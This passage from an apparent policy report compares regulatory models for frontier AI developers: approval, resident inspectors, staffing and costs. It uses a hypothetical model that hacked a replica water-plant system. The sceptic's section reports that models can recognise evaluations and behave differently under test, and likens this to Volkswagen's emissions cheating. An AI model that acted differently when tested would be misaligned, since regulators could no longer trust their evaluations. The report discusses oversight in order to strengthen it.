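Approval suits drugs partly because a drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, where a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Some models perform better with more computing time per question, and users can connect a model to other software. A regulator could have tested Calder 3 carefully, approved it and still missed the attack, because the attack needed a tool that Calder did not make.

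Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate developers instead of individual models. In their example, the law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion a year developing advanced general-purpose AI. Regulators could then deal with dangers that no test of a single model would reveal, such as the theft of a training method, a saboteur on the staff or two models that are dangerous only in combination. They do not say how strict the rules should be.

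The AI Now Institute reaches a similar view from studying drug regulation. It thinks FDA-style approval works best for finished applications, and that financial regulation may be a better guide for general models, whose possible harms nobody can list in advance. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to approval, and argues that governments should seriously consider requiring it for frontier models but need to make several preparations first.

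As a compromise, the FDA and manufacturers of medical devices that contain AI agree in advance which later changes are acceptable and which would require a new review. Rost considers this the standout innovation in the FDA's system. A similar plan for Calder 3 might allow faster versions but require new tests before Calder let the model control other software. It would also need to require a review when outsiders discovered a new danger, as the university did. Nobody has tried such a plan on a model of this kind. The FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, but none that used generative AI.

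### Inspectors who stay with one company

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they have their own offices. They can watch the control room, look at equipment and question staff on days when nobody has prepared for a visit.

This is an example of dedicated continuous supervision, in which the same officials concentrate on one company and receive information all the time instead of at an annual inspection. To use what they learn, they also need the access and discretion that Wills recommends.

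Supervisors can oversee a company without working in its offices. Some American bank supervisors work permanently in the banks, but British ones generally do not. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The teams spent most of their time reading reports, some of which the banks sent every day. They also met managers regularly and could ask how someone had become comfortable with a risky decision.

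A resident inspector at an AI developer would find most of the evidence in records of what the models had done, results of internal tests and alerts from the company's monitoring systems, and would learn little by walking around. Examiners who need access to the model weights should work on the premises, so that no copy has to leave the building.

On 27 June OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and let the hacking test continue. An outside supervisor who received the same alerts could have questioned that decision two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but might also have accepted the company's explanation.

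Working closely with the same company staff for years can weaken an official's independence even if nobody offers her anything, because she may come to admire them and share their view of what is normal. The hope of a much better-paid job at the company is a more obvious danger. The AI Now Institute gives the example of Scott Gottlieb, who joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation as FDA commissioner. Supervisors also promise companies confidentiality, so outsiders may not notice when a supervisor has become too lenient.

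The remedies Wills lists include moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised, and having another organisation review their decisions. Five years is a long time in AI, so a regulator might prefer to move supervisors every two or three years, although it would lose some knowledge of the company with each move.

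He also suggests examining one question across several companies. Bank supervisors did more of this after the 2008 financial crisis, when critics said that watching each bank separately had hidden risks the banks shared. A team that knew Calder well could judge whether its filter worked. Another team could try the free scanning tool on every developer's models and find out whether filtering one of them was enough to protect the water plants.

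### How many examiners a regulator needs

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, mostly American, in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and company accounts. Governments did more of the auditing themselves where risks were severe or uncertain, information was sensitive and a few firms dominated the market, while private auditors did more where there were many firms and the tests were routine.

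Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies, or experts they appoint, should run the AI tests that need deep access to a model or could reveal how to cause serious harm. Private auditors, overseen by officials, could check how a company manages risk, do most security audits and run standard tests. This supports using government evaluators for the most dangerous tests, as the SAFE AI Act does, rather than private verifiers, as the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills do. But the study mostly describes what governments do, and does not measure whether it works.

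*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), another version of the paper, estimates how many people the American public bodies employ for this work and adjusts the figures to an AI industry with revenue of $25 billion a year.

| Auditing system | Public staff | Adjusted to the AI industry | Technical specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
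| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Financial securities | 30 | Under 30 | 0–20% |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a country like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff. Their adjusted figures range from under 30 to 2,000, so the conclusion depends partly on a judgement about which sectors AI resembles. They also acknowledge that revenue is a poor guide to the work involved. If the industry's revenue grew tenfold, the estimated number of examiners would too, even if the number of developers stayed the same.

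Counting the work directly gives a similar staffing estimate. Stein and colleagues assume that testing for a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. A regulator that tested five developers for four threats each, with a separate team for every test, would need up to 240 people. Placing a team the size of the Federal Reserve's at each of ten developers would take 150 to 200 people.

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns $1 million a year. At that salary, 200 examiners would cost $200 million a year. This is twice what the House draft of June 2026 would have authorised for all of CAISI, according to FedScoop. But it is under 3% of the FDA's 2024 budget, which the AI Now Institute's *I. The Food and Drug Administration* puts at $7.2 billion. Congress could easily afford the examiners if it allowed the regulator to pay such salaries.

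The examiners would also need a lot of computing power. The AI Now Institute warns that the main American suppliers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, sell products that the regulator would have to oversee. A government computing centre would avoid this conflict, but it would take time to build.

### The case against using any sector as a model

A sceptic could reject all these comparisons. Unlike a reactor or a piece of meat, a frontier model can recognise a test and change its behaviour. Rost cites research in which models detected evaluations with up to 80 per cent accuracy. Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied thousands of accidents, but there may be few chances to learn from cases where a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Models also change so quickly that a rule may be out of date before anyone knows whether it worked.

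*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and finds many similar doubts about the comparison. Software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, private companies lead AI development, and governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Published model weights have no direct nuclear equivalent.

Hatz still finds the comparison with nuclear technology useful because it provides concepts, shows which policies are likely to fail and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study other sectors, even if AI does not closely resemble nuclear technology, but they do not justify copying those sectors' institutions. Several of the works call for a single outside body with a clear mandate for auditing or incident response. The sectors they draw on only partly support this, since American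 aviation has one main safety regulator but a separate board to investigate accidents.

Rost compared six arrangements, five for overseeing AI and one for nuclear materials. Oversight was generally weakest where the AI was most capable, as the sceptic would expect. But the companies with the most capable models also oversaw themselves voluntarily, so he cannot tell whether oversight was weak because of the models' capabilities or because of the weak institutions. He was also the only person who rated the arrangements.

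Regulators have dealt before with products that behave differently under test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. An AI regulator could similarly compare a model's test results with records of its normal use, which is another reason for continuous access. But investigators could question the Volkswagen engineers who wrote the software, whereas there might be nobody at Calder who knew that its model behaved differently in tests.

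The sceptic's point about accidents is harder to answer. A regulator that cannot safely wait for disasters has to learn from near misses instead. The university's finding about Calder 3 would then deserve the kind of investigation that follows a plane crash.

### What a new regulator could copy

The sceptic's doubts apply mainly to methods that depend on the product being regulated. Arrangements that depend on how officials behave should carry over better to AI, because an AI regulator would also employ people who avoid blame and protect their budgets.

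| Practice | What would have to change for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| One named decision-maker | Very little |
| Inspectors who follow the rule-writer's priorities | Very little, except that they must also be able to report that a rule is failing |
| A legal duty to publish findings | The regulator leaves out methods of attack, and an outsider checks what is missing |
| Routine plant inspection | Examiners get constant access to records, alerts and internal models |
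| One-time approval | The regulator reviews the model again when its abilities, tools or uses change |

The FDA used to have no single official in charge of its food programme. Nothing specific to food caused this problem, and it could easily recur if several agencies share responsibility for AI.

It is less certain that inspectors must report to the person who sets their priorities. The argument for this is stronger for frontier AI than for food, because AI rules and tests will have to change together and there is no large field force to break up. A regulator could start with inspectors who report to the rule-writer, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, and have an outside laboratory repeat some of their tests.

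A duty to publish needs the most careful drafting. The law could require the regulator to announce within a fixed time that Calder 3 had broken into a replica of a water plant's control system in seven of 20 attempts, and to say whether she had ordered a correction. She could withhold the name of the scanning tool and the steps of the attack. Water plant managers would need some of those details to protect their systems, so she would have to send them a fuller, confidential version.
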